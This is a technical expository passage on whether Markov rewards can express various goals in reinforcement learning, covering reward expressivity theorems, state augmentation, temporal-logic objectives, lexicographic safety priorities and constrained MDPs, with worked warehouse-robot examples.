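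In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no reward. Clearly more sets had one under the looser reading than under the strict one. Fewer sets had a reward when the acceptable policies differed more from each other, and the proof for the labels explains why. Two policies can be the only acceptable ones only if they differ in a single state, because otherwise any reward that makes both acceptable also makes mixtures of the two acceptable. In the standard environment, only 8 of the 80 other policies differ from a given policy in a single state, so at most one random pair in ten is expressible. These results show that the failures are not confined to a few contrived examples, although a random set of policies is rarely one that anyone would want.

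In a second experiment, an agent moved around a four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and a wall. It slipped sideways 35% of the time. The acceptable set contained two extremely cautious policies that never steered towards the goal when next to the fire and relied on slips to make progress. Abel and colleagues trained Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, on two rewards. One came from their own algorithm, and the other was the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Each of the 50 runs had 250 episodes of ten steps.

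Q-learning quickly found an acceptable policy with the designed reward but ended slightly short of one with the usual reward, because the usual reward makes different policies optimal. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the designed reward had an advantage because it already contained a lot of information about the right behaviour.

### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate study three classes of goals that people plausibly have, instead of random sets. They keep the discount factor fixed and require the reward to reproduce a complete ranking of policies, including stochastic ones.

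In the first class, policies are ranked by their expected returns under several rewards. A single Markov reward reproduces the ranking if and only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. The "if" part is immediate because a weighted sum of Markov rewards is itself a Markov reward. The "only if" part uses visits again. Two policies with the same expected return under every original reward are tied in the ranking, so they must also have the same expected return under the new reward. These expected returns are all linear in the visits, and a linear function that stays constant whenever several others do is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The rest of the proof shows that policies produce enough different visits for this argument to apply.

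For example, suppose the robot serves one of two customers at each step, and the manager wants to maximize the smaller of their two expected totals. If the robot serves the first customer with probability x, the totals are proportional to x and 1 − x, so the only best choice is x = ½. A weighted sum of the totals is linear in x, so its maximum is at x = 0 or x = 1 unless every x is equally good.

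Skalse and Abate obtain similar results for strict priorities between objectives, for ranking policies by how many objectives reach a threshold, and for maximizing one reward subject to a minimum for another. The exceptions are special cases, such as when a single objective decides the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, which says that if a group is indifferent whenever all its members are, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

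### Attitudes to risk

The second class consists of risk-averse tasks. To make a robot avoid gambles in terms of one Markov reward, we could have it maximize another whose return is a strictly concave, increasing function of the first return. Skalse and Abate prove that no such reward exists when the discount is constant and at least ½, because if two Markov rewards rank all infinite sequences of transitions the same way, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

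Their proof is geometric, but we can reach the same result by finding points of indifference, as in the vNM construction, with discounted time in place of probability. Let b be the transition with the largest reward under the first reward function, w the one with the smallest, and t any other. Repeating t forever has the same return as some endless sequence of only b and w, because a discount factor of at least ½ allows the discounted share of b to take any value from 0 to 1. These two sequences must also have equal returns under the second reward function. So if t's reward is 80% of the way from w's to b's under the first function, it must also be 80% of the way under the second.

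Skalse and Abate were unsure whether the theorem needs a minimum discount. It does, although the minimum may not be exactly ½. If the discount is 0.2 and three transitions have rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1, later rewards add up to at most 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 0.25. This is less than the smallest gap between two rewards, so the history with the higher reward at the first difference ranks higher. Giving the same transitions rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, in that order, produces the same ranking, but no scaling and shift turns each transition's first reward into its second.

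The theorem rules out exponential utility, although the memorylessness theorem supplied a Markov reward for it by allowing each transition its own multiplier. The theorem also covers all sequences, including impossible ones. If the environment branches like a tree, so that the robot can reach each state by only one path, a reward can produce any curve. Skalse and Abate give this case little weight because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not work in another environment.

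### What the robot could have done

In the third class, which Skalse and Abate call "modal" tasks, a goal depends on what is possible as well as on what happens. Their main example is that the agent should always be able to return to where it started, whether or not it ever does. They formalize such a goal as a reward r(s, a, T) that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities T.

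In any one environment, an ordinary reward is enough, since we can insert the known T into the formula. In the warehouse, the manager could list every aisle from which the robot cannot get back and penalize entering it, but the list changes if someone locks a door. One ordinary reward works in all environments only if the modal reward's dependence on T never affects the ranking of policies, in which case Skalse and Abate call the modal reward "vacuous". They argue that a different reward for each environment is not enough, because the point of reinforcement learning is to pursue a task in an unknown environment.

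This failure is weaker than the one for the labels, where no Markov reward exists even with a perfect map. A modal goal also violates Bowling and colleagues' assumption that preferences over histories don't depend on the environment. The robot could produce the same history in two buildings, but the manager would approve only in the building where the robot could have turned back.

A task without a Markov reward may still be learnable. Algorithms already exist for several of the multi-objective and risk-sensitive goals. For modal goals, Skalse and Abate sketch an agent that learns how easily it could return to the start from each state and uses this estimate to adjust its reward.

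### Other ways to state an objective

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The policies may act at random but depend only on the current state. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, the paper determines whether the first is at least as expressive as the second. The table shows five of the 17, each with a ranking it cannot produce.

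| Objective | Score of a policy | A ranking it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | Expected discounted sum | All policies that are certain to deliver eventually are equally good, and better than never delivering |
| Reward machine | The same, but the reward can also depend on a finite memory of the past | The same ranking |
| Long-run average reward | Expected average per step | One policy is better than another because of a difference that occurs only early on |
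| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula such as "eventually deliver" is true | Three deterministic policies in strict order, in a deterministic environment |
| Utility of the whole history | Expected utility | All policies that succeed at least half the time are equally good, and better than the rest |

The first row holds because discounted value is continuous in the policy. Suppose a robot waits with probability p at each step and otherwise delivers its parcel. For any p below 1, it is certain to deliver eventually. As p approaches 1, its discounted value approaches that of waiting forever. If all policies that are certain to deliver had the same value, waiting forever would have that value too, so discounted value can't rank these policies equally and above waiting forever. The long-run average reward can jump at p = 1, so it can express this ranking if the robot earns a reward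 of 1 at every step after delivery.

Surprisingly, an arbitrary function of a discounted return can express any utility over whole histories. This works if the rewards and the discount are chosen so that every history has a different return, because the return then identifies the history. Subramani and colleagues concede that this requires unlimited precision, which no computer has. They also prove that two policies have the same discounted visits if and only if they produce the same lottery over histories. The visits of the four label policies therefore contain enough information to tell the good ones from the bad, but a Markov reward can't do so because it has to combine the visits linearly.

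The objectives at the top of the ordering can express almost anything, but Subramani and colleagues doubt that anyone can optimize them in general. None of the more practical objectives can express everything the others can. Average reward, temporal logic and reward machines can each produce rankings of policies that the other two cannot.

### Do the counterexamples refute the hypothesis?

Bowling and colleagues object to the counterexample with the unreached state because achieving the goal would require the agent to experience something impossible. They attribute this problem to defining goals by behaviour. Their manager compares policies only by the lotteries over histories that those policies produce, so two policies that never act differently are equally good by assumption. One of Pitis's axioms also excludes the counterexample's preferences.

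This reply is convincing in most practical cases. A manager who cares how the robot would behave in a fire usually believes a fire is possible. If so, the two policies produce different histories with some small probability, and a reward can distinguish them. Or the manager may plan to move the robot to a building where the state does occur, in which case preferences over histories already determine which policy is better there. The reply does not cover someone who is certain the state will never occur and still cares what the robot would do in it. Bowling and colleagues exclude that person's goal by definition, without showing that it is incoherent.

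The policies for choosing labels, however, produce different histories. Suppose the manager's utility is the number of parcels whose label differs from the previous one. These preferences satisfy all four vNM axioms but violate temporal γ-indifference, which allows an earlier transition to shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but not to reverse it or create a difference where there was none. After a red label at the first bay, the manager prefers blue to red at the second, and after a blue label, the manager prefers red to blue. If the manager would prefer one colour at the second bay with nothing before it, using that colour at the first bay reverses the preference. If the manager would be indifferent, either first label creates a preference.

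The label task therefore has no Markov reward, because it breaks the fifth axiom. Abel and colleagues had proved this directly, and their proof also shows that the task has no suitable reward in this particular environment. Breaking the axiom doesn't establish that, since a goal can break it and still have a suitable reward in one environment, as in the example of the robot with the key and the door.

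So the label task refutes the claim that a Markov reward can express every goal. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the robot's observations leave out relevant information, namely the last label it used. If the robot could see that label, a Markov reward of 1 for each change of colour would be enough. This defence is better than accepting only goals that satisfy the fifth axiom, since it would be odd to deny that wanting two bays to use different colours is a goal.

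## Adding memory to the state

As the label task showed, whether a reward is Markov depends on what the state contains. A designer can make a history-dependent reward Markov through state augmentation, which means adding information about the past to the state.

### The whole history as the state

The crudest augmentation, making the entire history h the state, always works for preferences that satisfy the four vNM axioms. The history-dependent reward r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h) is then Markov, because h is the current state.

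Treating each history as a state makes the number of states enormous. The warehouse robot has six actions, so there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, sequences of ten actions. At one ten-step run per second, the robot would need almost two years to try each sequence once. Unless its algorithm can generalize between histories, it has to learn about each one separately. Planning is no easier, because dynamic programming has to compute a value for every history.

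Many goals need far less memory. The goal with the key and the door needs only one extra bit, which records whether the robot has picked up the key. The earlier reward of 1 and discount of 0 for opening the door then work in any building, provided they apply only when the bit is on. Adding the bit doubles the number of states, however long the histories are.

### Merging histories

Pitis gives a general way to discard the parts of the past that don't matter, based on the manager's preferences about what should follow each history. Two histories go into the same new state if they end in the same original state and the manager ranks all later plans the same way after both. In the key and door example, this gives three groups for each original state: the robot has no key yet, it has the key but hasn't used it, or it has finished. The discount of 0 above made the third group unnecessary.

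If we apply the same rule to lotteries over continuations, the argument behind the memorylessness theorem also gives us a reward. For each merged state M, let u_M be a vNM utility function for the continuations from M, with u_M(ε) = 0. If transition t leads from M to the merged state M′, then

u_M(t·A) = r(M, t) + m(M, t)u_M′(A)

because u_M(t·A) and u_M′(A) both represent the manager's preferences after t.

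Every goal that satisfies the vNM axioms therefore has a Markov reward and a positive multiplier on the merged states, although some multipliers may exceed 1. No smaller memory would work with positive multipliers, because the manager would have to rank continuations the same way after two histories that require different rankings.

How much memory merging saves depends on the goal. If the manager wants equal numbers of red and blue labels, the robot only has to remember the difference between the two counts. After ten labels, that difference has 11 possible values, compared with 1,024 possible sequences. But if the manager wants the second half of the sequence to repeat the first half exactly, no two sequences of ten labels can be merged, because each needs a different continuation.

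Pitis warns that the merged set may be uncountable even if the original set of states is finite. This can happen only if there are uncountably many actions, such as a motor speed that can be any real number, because finitely many states and countably many actions give only countably many finite histories, and merging can't increase their number. A more common difficulty is finding the groups, since checking that two histories belong in the same group can mean comparing infinitely many continuations.

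### Reward machines

With a reward machine, the designer writes down the memory instead of deriving it from preferences. The designer specifies a finite set of memory states, a rule for how events change the memory, and a reward for each change. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process in which each state pairs an environment state with a memory state. The number of states is at most the number of environment states times the number of memory states.

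If the manager wants a delivery every day but never by the same route two days running, the machine needs to store yesterday's route and today's route so far. Each is "none", "wet square" or "top row", so the memory has 3 × 3 = 9 states. With seven observations, there are at most 63 pairs of observation and memory state, and a learner has to estimate 63 × 6 = 378 values instead of millions. Because the designer wrote the memory rule, the learner can work out what reward each step would have earned under each of the nine memory states and update all nine estimates at once, so it doesn't need nine times as much experience.

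*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* notes that an optimal policy for the pairs needs no further memory, and that a learner can construct the pairs as it encounters them, without a model of the environment. Abel and Ho accordingly list this kind of goal as more expressive than Markov reward but still suited to dynamic programming. However, no finite machine can express the goal of equal numbers of red and blue labels for sequences of arbitrary length, because the difference between the counts has no upper limit.

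It also matters whether the robot can see the memory. Bowling and colleagues report that a 2022 paper by Abel and others, on expressing non-Markov reward to a Markov agent, resolves the label counterexample with a simple way of constructing states. The memory is the last label ("none", "red" or "blue"), so two bays give at most six states. Suppose instead that only the manager remembers the last label and gives the robot a reward of 1 for each change of colour. This ranks the four original policies correctly, but it can confuse a learner that sees only the bay. If the robot chooses colours at random at the first bay, red and blue at the second bay bring the same average reward, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. If it can see the last label, it can learn to choose the other colour.

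### Objectives that discount differently

A reward can need memory even when it combines objectives that don't. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* describes someone who chooses each day between work and play. Playing has a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. Working has a reward of 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives these values:

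| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow, by the same calculation, the best plan will again be to play for one day and then start working. Someone who recalculates every day will play forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

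To follow the original plan, the agent must remember how much weight has shifted from play to work. After three days, the weights are 0.5³ = 0.125 for play and 0.9³ = 0.729 for work. On day t, counting from 0, playing is better only if 0.5 × 0.5ᵗ is greater than 0.3 × 0.9ᵗ. This is true on day 0 but not on day 1, when playing is worth 0.25 and working is worth 0.27.

The paper proves that this problem is general. It assumes that:

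- each objective and the combined preference satisfy the vNM axioms and dynamic consistency, which rules out changing plans as in the example;
- if every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined preference (Pareto indifference);
- the method works for any objectives that meet the first condition, and each objective can affect the result.

If there are three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two, no combined preference that ignores history can satisfy all of these axioms. The main step in the proof is short. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is a weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ plus a constant. Take two plans that could follow an action, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between their values for the two objectives just after the action. Before the action, each difference is smaller by that objective's discount factor. If the combined preference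 has its own discount factor γ, then

w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂ = γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂)

If the plans have equal value under the first objective, then Δ₁ = 0 and γ must equal γ₂. For two plans with equal value under the second objective, γ must equal γ₁. Both can be true only if the two objectives have the same discount factor.

Letting the weights depend on history solves this problem. After each action, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. This adds one number per objective to the state, whereas storing a full history of H steps would take on the order of (|S| + |A|)ᴴ states, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of original states and actions. In the example, adding the day to the state is enough, because the weights depend only on the day. With a combined discount of 0.9, working always has a reward of 0.3, and playing on day t has a reward of 0.5 × (5/9)ᵗ. The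 axioms don't determine the combined discount, and the paper leaves it as a question about values.

Perfect consistency also means that the first day's preferences govern every later day. The paper suggests a compromise, called historical discounting, which gradually moves the weights back towards those of the present decision maker. In one example, the agent's preferences change over the first ten days in favour of occasional play. With a setting of 0.95, where 1 means full commitment to the first day's plan, the agent plays once, works for 23 days, and then plays every tenth day. This is worth 3.163 under the first day's preferences, compared with a maximum of 3.200.

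### Keeping track of the return

A manager may also care about the total reward in a way that no plain sum captures. Suppose a robot should collect exactly three apples. Without memory, it can't tell whether the next apple brings it closer to the target or takes it too far. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* adds a number called the stock to the state. The stock starts at some chosen c₀ and changes with each reward:

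cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁)/γ

In the apple example, c₀ is −3, each apple has a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, so the stock shows how many apples the robot still needs. With discounting, dividing by γ converts this shortfall into the next step's rewards. If γ = ½ and the robot is still 2 short after today's apple, it needs 4 apples tomorrow, because each counts half as much.

Let x be the initial stock plus the return, and suppose the manager wants to maximize the expected value of f(x). For the apples, f(x) = −|x|. Without discounting, a suitable Markov reward is the change in f at each step, f(cₜ₊₁) − f(cₜ). This gives +1 for each of the first three apples and −1 for each one after. A similar reward works with discounting if there is some α for which f(γx) = αf(x) for all x. The reward is αf(cₜ₊₁) − f(cₜ), with discount factor α instead of γ. α is γ for absolute distance and γ² for squared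 distance.

The paper's algorithms keep track of the whole distribution of returns instead of its mean. They are guaranteed to work for tasks that end if the manager's way of scoring distributions meets two conditions. The first is a version of independence: if one option is at least as good as another from every starting state and stock, it must still be at least as good when the start is random. The second is that multiplying all returns by γ must never reverse a preference. For endless discounted tasks, the paper adds a sufficient condition, which is that a small change in the distribution can change the score only by a proportionally small amount. These are the guarantees for six goals:

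| Goal | f(x) | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected return | x | Tasks that end, and endless discounted tasks |
| Smallest expected distance from a target | −\|x\| | Tasks that end, and endless discounted tasks |
| Best average over the worst outcomes | min(x, 0) | Tasks that end, and endless discounted tasks |
| Highest chance of beating a target | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | Tasks that end |
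| Smallest expected squared distance from a target | −x² | Tasks that end |
| Highest chance of beating a target by a fixed margin c | 1 if x > c, otherwise 0 | Tasks that end, without discounting |

For undiscounted tasks that end, the algorithms can optimize any expected utility of the return. Marthe and colleagues showed that without the stock, dynamic programming can optimize only the mean and exponential utility. In endless tasks, the fourth goal can fail for the same reason as in the example of the robot at the lift. If the agent can beat a target of 0 by collecting a reward of 1 at any time, waiting one more step never hurts, but waiting forever earns nothing and so misses the target.

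The third goal, which finance calls conditional value-at-risk, needs an extra step. Consider the robot's worst half of outcomes. If it crosses the wet square, these are −2 and 8 in equal parts, with an average of 3. Going round always gives 6. For a fraction τ of the worst outcomes, the average equals the largest possible value, over all c, of

−c + E[min(c + G, 0)]/τ

where G is the return. For crossing, the best c is −8, which gives 8 + 2 × ¼ × (−10) = 3. With c fixed, the goal is an expected utility and has a Markov reward on the augmented state. But the best c depends on which returns the environment allows, so the manager can't choose a single reward that will work in every warehouse.

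The stock can be any real number, so the new state set may be infinite. If rewards are whole numbers and there is no discounting, the stock is always a whole number. A neural network agent can handle an infinite state set. In the paper's experiments, a single trained agent achieved various chosen scores in the video game Pong, depending on its starting stock.

### Goals on endless histories

Some goals, such as "visit A infinitely often", concern an endless history. Engineers write them in temporal logic, which adds terms like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. They then translate the formula into an automaton, a finite memory that updates at each step of the history and has some of its transitions marked. The history meets the goal if the automaton can take marked transitions infinitely often.

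Even with unlimited memory, no reward with bounded values and a fixed discount below 1 can express the goal "visit A infinitely often" in every environment. Such a reward would have to give every history that meets the goal a higher return than every history that doesn't.

1. "Avoid A for n steps, then stay there forever" meets the goal, and "stay at A for m steps, then avoid it forever" doesn't. The first must therefore have the higher return for every n and m.
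2. Because of discounting, the distant future counts for almost nothing. As n grows, the return of the first history approaches that of never visiting A. As m grows, the return of the second approaches that of always staying at A.
3. So never visiting A must have at least as high a return as always staying there, which contradicts the assumption.

A discount that varies between transitions avoids this problem. Let each visit to A have a reward of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, and let everything else have a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. After k visits, the total is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which reaches 1 only if the visits never stop. All histories that meet the goal therefore get the same, highest total, without any memory. However, this reward can still rank gambles incorrectly. Ten guaranteed visits are worth 0.65, while a gamble with equal chances of visiting A forever or never is worth 0.5. A manager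 who cares only about the goal should prefer the gamble. Raising the discount at A to 0.99 only increases the number of guaranteed visits needed to outrank the gamble to 69.

The paper on omega-regular objectives uses average reward instead. Its method covers goals for which a successful history stays successful when any finite sequence of steps is added before it. "Visit A infinitely often" and "eventually stay at A forever" qualify, but "never enter the cold store" doesn't. The robot must also be able to get from any state to any other. The method takes the goal's automaton, gives a reward of 1 for each marked transition, and adds an action that resets the memory but incurs a penalty. The size of the new state set is at most the number of environment states times the number of automaton states.

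Resets are needed because the memory can get stuck. Suppose the goal is either to eventually stay at A forever or to eventually stay away from A forever. The automaton commits to one of these, and without a reset the robot can't switch to the other. If the penalty for resetting is large enough, any policy that depends only on the pairs and maximizes average reward also maximizes the probability of meeting the goal. The penalty required depends on the environment.

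This guarantee covers the best policy but not the ranking of all policies. A robot that visits A at ever longer intervals meets the goal of visiting A infinitely often, but its average reward is 0, the same as if it never went. If the goal is to eventually stay at A forever, a robot could stay for one step and reset, then stay for two steps and reset, and so on. It would never meet the goal, but its average reward would match that of a robot that stays forever.

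"Never enter the cold store" can also be expressed as an average reward with one bit of memory added to the state. The robot earns 1 per step until it first enters the cold store and 0 afterwards, so its expected average reward is the probability that it never enters. But a robot that enters once while exploring can never earn anything again, so it can't learn to do better without a restart.

A policy that combines two simple goals can require unlimited memory. Suppose staying away from A earns 1 per step, and the manager wants the highest average reward among policies that visit A infinitely often. A robot that visits A at ever longer intervals achieves an average of 1, but it must keep a count that grows without limit. With finite memory, the robot can make k visits to the rewarding state between visits to A, for an average of k/(k + 2). For an average of 0.99, k must be 198. The paper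 proves that finite memory is always enough to get arbitrarily close to the best average. Its construction adds a bit that switches on at random. When the bit is on, the robot has to take a marked transition before it goes back to earning reward.

### Does unlimited memory make the hypothesis empty?

A sceptic can object that these repairs make the reward hypothesis impossible to refute. Whenever a critic finds a goal that no Markov reward can express, a defender can add to the state whatever information the reward depends on. Under the vNM axioms, storing the whole history always works, which is why Bowling and colleagues call this version of the hypothesis trivially true.

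The first four axioms still rule out some goals. However much memory a reward uses, maximizing its expected sum over finite histories means maximizing an expected utility, so the resulting preferences satisfy these axioms. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second payoff of 0 or 1. The manager wants a high average total but heavily penalizes variance, so the agent should choose the opposite of what it received. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding memory. In this environment, remembering the first payoff is enough for a Markov reward to produce the right behaviour.

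But the manager's preferences also violate independence. Suppose the manager scores a lottery by its mean minus three times its variance. The manager then prefers a guaranteed payoff of 1 to a guaranteed payoff of 0. If we replace each payoff with a coin toss between that payoff and 0, the first lottery scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and the second still scores 0, so the preference reverses. No reward can reproduce this ranking of lotteries, whatever the agent remembers.

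For goals that satisfy the vNM axioms, the sceptic is right that the hypothesis adds nothing about reward to the vNM theorem. It becomes informative again when it specifies a limit on memory. For example, the claim that a goal has a Markov reward with nine memory states is true of the alternating routes but false of equal numbers of red and blue labels, which have no Markov reward with any finite number of memory states. An engineer can also use such a claim to work out how much larger the learning problem will be.

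## Goals that break the expected-utility axioms

If a goal violates only temporal γ-indifference, giving the agent more memory can make the goal expressible as a reward function. More memory doesn't help if the goal violates one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms, which are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. To refute the reward hypothesis even for agents with unlimited memory, a critic therefore needs a reasonable goal that violates at least one vNM axiom.

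### Values that resist comparison

Suppose a hospital robot can take medicine first to the patient who has waited longest or to the patient who will benefit most. A doctor may think one choice is fairer, the other does more good, and neither is better overall. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* raises this kind of problem for the completeness axiom. It cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice may likewise have no common measure, but anyone who writes a reward function has to assume they do.

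The doctor isn't indifferent between the fair delivery and the more beneficial one. An indifferent doctor would prefer whichever option was slightly improved, and so would choose the fair delivery if it arrived a minute sooner. If a doctor still has no preference after that improvement, their preferences violate completeness.

A defender of the axiom can reply that the robot has to go somewhere, and that gaps in its preferences can leave it with a worse plan than it started with. Suppose each plan has expected scores for fairness and benefit, and the doctor prefers one plan to another only if the first scores at least as high on both and higher on one. Plan A scores (2, 1) and plan B scores (1, 2). Plan A⁻ is the same as A except that the robot sets off late, and it scores (1.9, 1). A robot on plan A may switch to B, since neither is better, and then to A⁻ for the same reason, even though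 A⁻ is worse than A. To avoid this, the robot must remember the plans it has given up and refuse any plan worse than one of them.

The economist Robert Aumann thought that completeness was too much to require of people. In 1962 he showed that without it, the other axioms and a suitable form of continuity still guarantee a utility function for which u(A) > u(B) whenever A is better than B. But a higher utility no longer implies a preference. For the doctor, any weighted sum of the two scores with positive weights is such a utility function. A robot that maximizes such a sum never swaps A for something worse, even if it has no memory.

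However, the utility is no longer unique up to scale. If benefit counts double, A is worth 4 and B is worth 5. If fairness counts double, A is worth 5 and B is worth 4. Both utilities are consistent with all of the doctor's preferences, but a robot maximizing the first would go to B, and a robot maximizing the second would go to A.

The doctor's goal is therefore a counterexample to the formal hypothesis, which requires the reward to rank policies exactly as the goal does. It meets the weaker condition that Abel and colleagues use for partial orders, which only requires the reward to agree with the comparisons that someone actually makes. The objection matters little in practice, because a robot with either reward never picks a plan when the doctor thinks another available plan is better. But the engineer has to choose the weights if the doctor doesn't.

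### Preferences that go in a circle

Transitivity has fewer critics, but a sensible-looking rule can break it. Suppose a manager compares routes on speed, energy and safety, and prefers whichever route wins on two of the three. The routes X, Y and Z rank as follows:

- Speed: X, Y, Z
- Energy: Z, X, Y
- Safety: Y, Z, X

X beats Y on speed and energy, Y beats Z on speed and safety, and Z beats X on energy and safety.

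Each comparison looks reasonable, but Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can involve such a cycle. They seem right about any goal meant to guide action. The manager would always prefer a different route from the one the robot takes, and a manager who paid a little for each change would soon be back at the first route with less money. The rule fails because it counts wins but ignores their size. Weighing how much faster or safer each route is would remove the cycle.

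### Strict priorities

Suppose the manager puts avoiding injuries ahead of everything else and compares delivery times only between equally safe plans. A fast delivery is better than a slow one, and a slow one is better than an injury. Continuity requires some gamble between the fast delivery and the injury to be exactly as good as the slow delivery. But any gamble with a chance of injury is worse than the slow delivery, and a gamble with no chance of injury is just the fast delivery, which is better, so these preferences violate continuity.

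Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that preferences without continuity still have a utility, but its values are vectors. We compare these vectors lexicographically, by the first coordinate where they differ, as a dictionary orders words. The preferences determine the utility up to multiplying each coordinate by a positive number, adding a constant to it, and adding multiples of higher-priority coordinates to lower-priority ones.

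Shakerinava and colleagues extend this theorem to histories. They prove that completeness, transitivity, independence and their version of memorylessness hold if and only if

u(t·h) = r(t) + Γ(t)u(h)

where u and r are now vectors and u(ε) = 0. Γ(t) is a matrix in place of the single multiplier. It is either zero, for a transition that ends the task, or it has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it. The zeros prevent a lower priority from affecting a higher one.

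A finite number of coordinates is always enough when there are finitely many outcomes. The published theorem wrongly extends this to histories, of which there are infinitely many. Suppose there is only one possible transition, and the manager regards each extra step as infinitely more important than all the steps before it. These preferences satisfy all four conditions, but they need a new coordinate for every length of history.

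Two coordinates are enough for the manager who worries about injuries. Shakerinava and colleagues describe such a manager with an axiom called Safety First, which says that one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. If continuity holds among the safe outcomes, the first coordinate is minus the probability of an accident. The second is the expected utility, with accidents counted as 0. With memorylessness, an ordinary transition t followed by a future h has

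u₁(t·h) = u₁(h)
u₂(t·h) = (1 + u₁(h))r(t) + γ(t)u₂(h)

The factor 1 + u₁(h) is the probability that the future is safe. Suppose the robot earns 2 and then faces a 10% risk of an accident, earning another 5 if no accident occurs, with no discounting. The future is worth (−0.1, 4.5), and including the first reward gives (−0.1, 0.9 × 2 + 4.5) = (−0.1, 6.3). The 2 is multiplied by 0.9 because it counts only if no accident follows, since all histories with an accident are equally bad.

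Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that lexicographic goals, like ordinary rewards, always have a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal from every state of a finite Markov environment. Their proof requires every diagonal entry of Γ to be below 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover their main example, Safety First, where the entry that multiplies u₁ is 1.

The result still holds there if every γ(t) is below 1. Let f(s) be the lowest accident probability the robot can achieve from state s, with f = 1 after an accident. A robot that always picks an action with the lowest expected f at the next step keeps the expected value of f constant. This expected value is at least the probability that an accident has already happened, so the robot's accident probability never exceeds f at the start, which is the lowest possible. Choosing among these safest actions is then an ordinary discounted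 problem.

The argument for strict priorities is that some goals should never be traded for others. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest keeping an AI system inside a secure test environment as a possible top priority. But a lower priority affects a choice only when the options tie exactly on the higher one. If a delivery robot ranks safety above speed and learns its accident risks from experience, it will almost never estimate two risks as equal, so speed will almost never affect its choices. If standing still is slightly safer than moving, it will never deliver anything. A manager who allows deliveries is already accepting a small risk in return for a benefit. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives that can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

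They also note that a single reward may be enough in a known environment. Suppose that, among policies without memory or randomness, any two accident probabilities are either equal or at least 0.01 apart, and the other objective never varies by more than 10. A penalty of 1,001 per accident then makes the manager's preferred policy optimal. In another building, where a shortcut raises the risk by only 0.0001, the penalty lowers the robot's expected reward by about 0.1, so the robot will take the shortcut if doing so gains 10 on the other objective. Even in the first building, the penalty doesn't reproduce the manager's ranking of policies that randomize, and Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can reproduce it except in special cases.

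### Constraints on averages

Many engineers would rather state a limit than a strict priority. A delivery company might want to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping average energy use within a limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives the example of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximizes the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of others above set thresholds.

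We can represent each outcome as a pair (reward, slack), where slack is how far the outcome stays within the limit. A lottery is feasible if its expected slack is at least 0. Feasible lotteries are preferred to infeasible ones, and among feasible lotteries, those with higher expected reward are preferred.

This goal breaks the independence axiom. The outcome (1, 0) is preferred to (3, −1) because (3, −1) is infeasible. Mixing each outcome evenly with (0, 1) gives averages of (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0). Both are feasible, so the second mixture is preferred, which reverses the original order.

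The goal also violates continuity. The pair (3, 0) is better than (1, 0), which is better than (0, −1). Any mixture of (3, 0) and (0, −1) has negative slack unless the chance of (0, −1) is zero, so no mixture is exactly as good as (1, 0).

Bowling and colleagues make the same two points with an example that needs a correction. Its four histories have these totals:

| History | Reward | Slack |
|---|---|---|
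| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Bowling and colleagues mix with RR to show that independence fails, which works because RR is feasible. In their continuity argument, however, they treat RR as infeasible, which contradicts the table. They also mistakenly mix the middle lottery with the worst one instead of the best with the worst. Both problems disappear if we take LR as the worst lottery and mix it with the best one, an even chance of RL or RR. The best lottery has no slack, so adding any chance of LR makes it infeasible.

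In Szepesvári's example, the best way to meet such a goal is to act randomly. A robot on the left can stay, which gives a (reward, slack) of (0, 0), or move right, which gives (1, −1). A robot on the right can only stay, which gives (1, 1). The discount is 0, so only the first step counts. The robot starts on the left with probability 0.8 and moves right from there with probability q, so its expected reward is 0.2 + 0.8q and its expected slack is 0.2 − 0.8q. Expected slack can't be negative, so the best q is ¼, which gives an expected reward of 0.4. Never moving would give only 0.2, and always moving would break the limit.

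The best policy therefore has to randomize, and no Markov reward can make such a policy the only optimal one. Merging the two numbers into a single reward, such as reward + λ × slack, does not change this. Moving right from the left is then worth 1 − λ, and staying is worth 0. The robot always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, every value of q is optimal, including those that break the limit.

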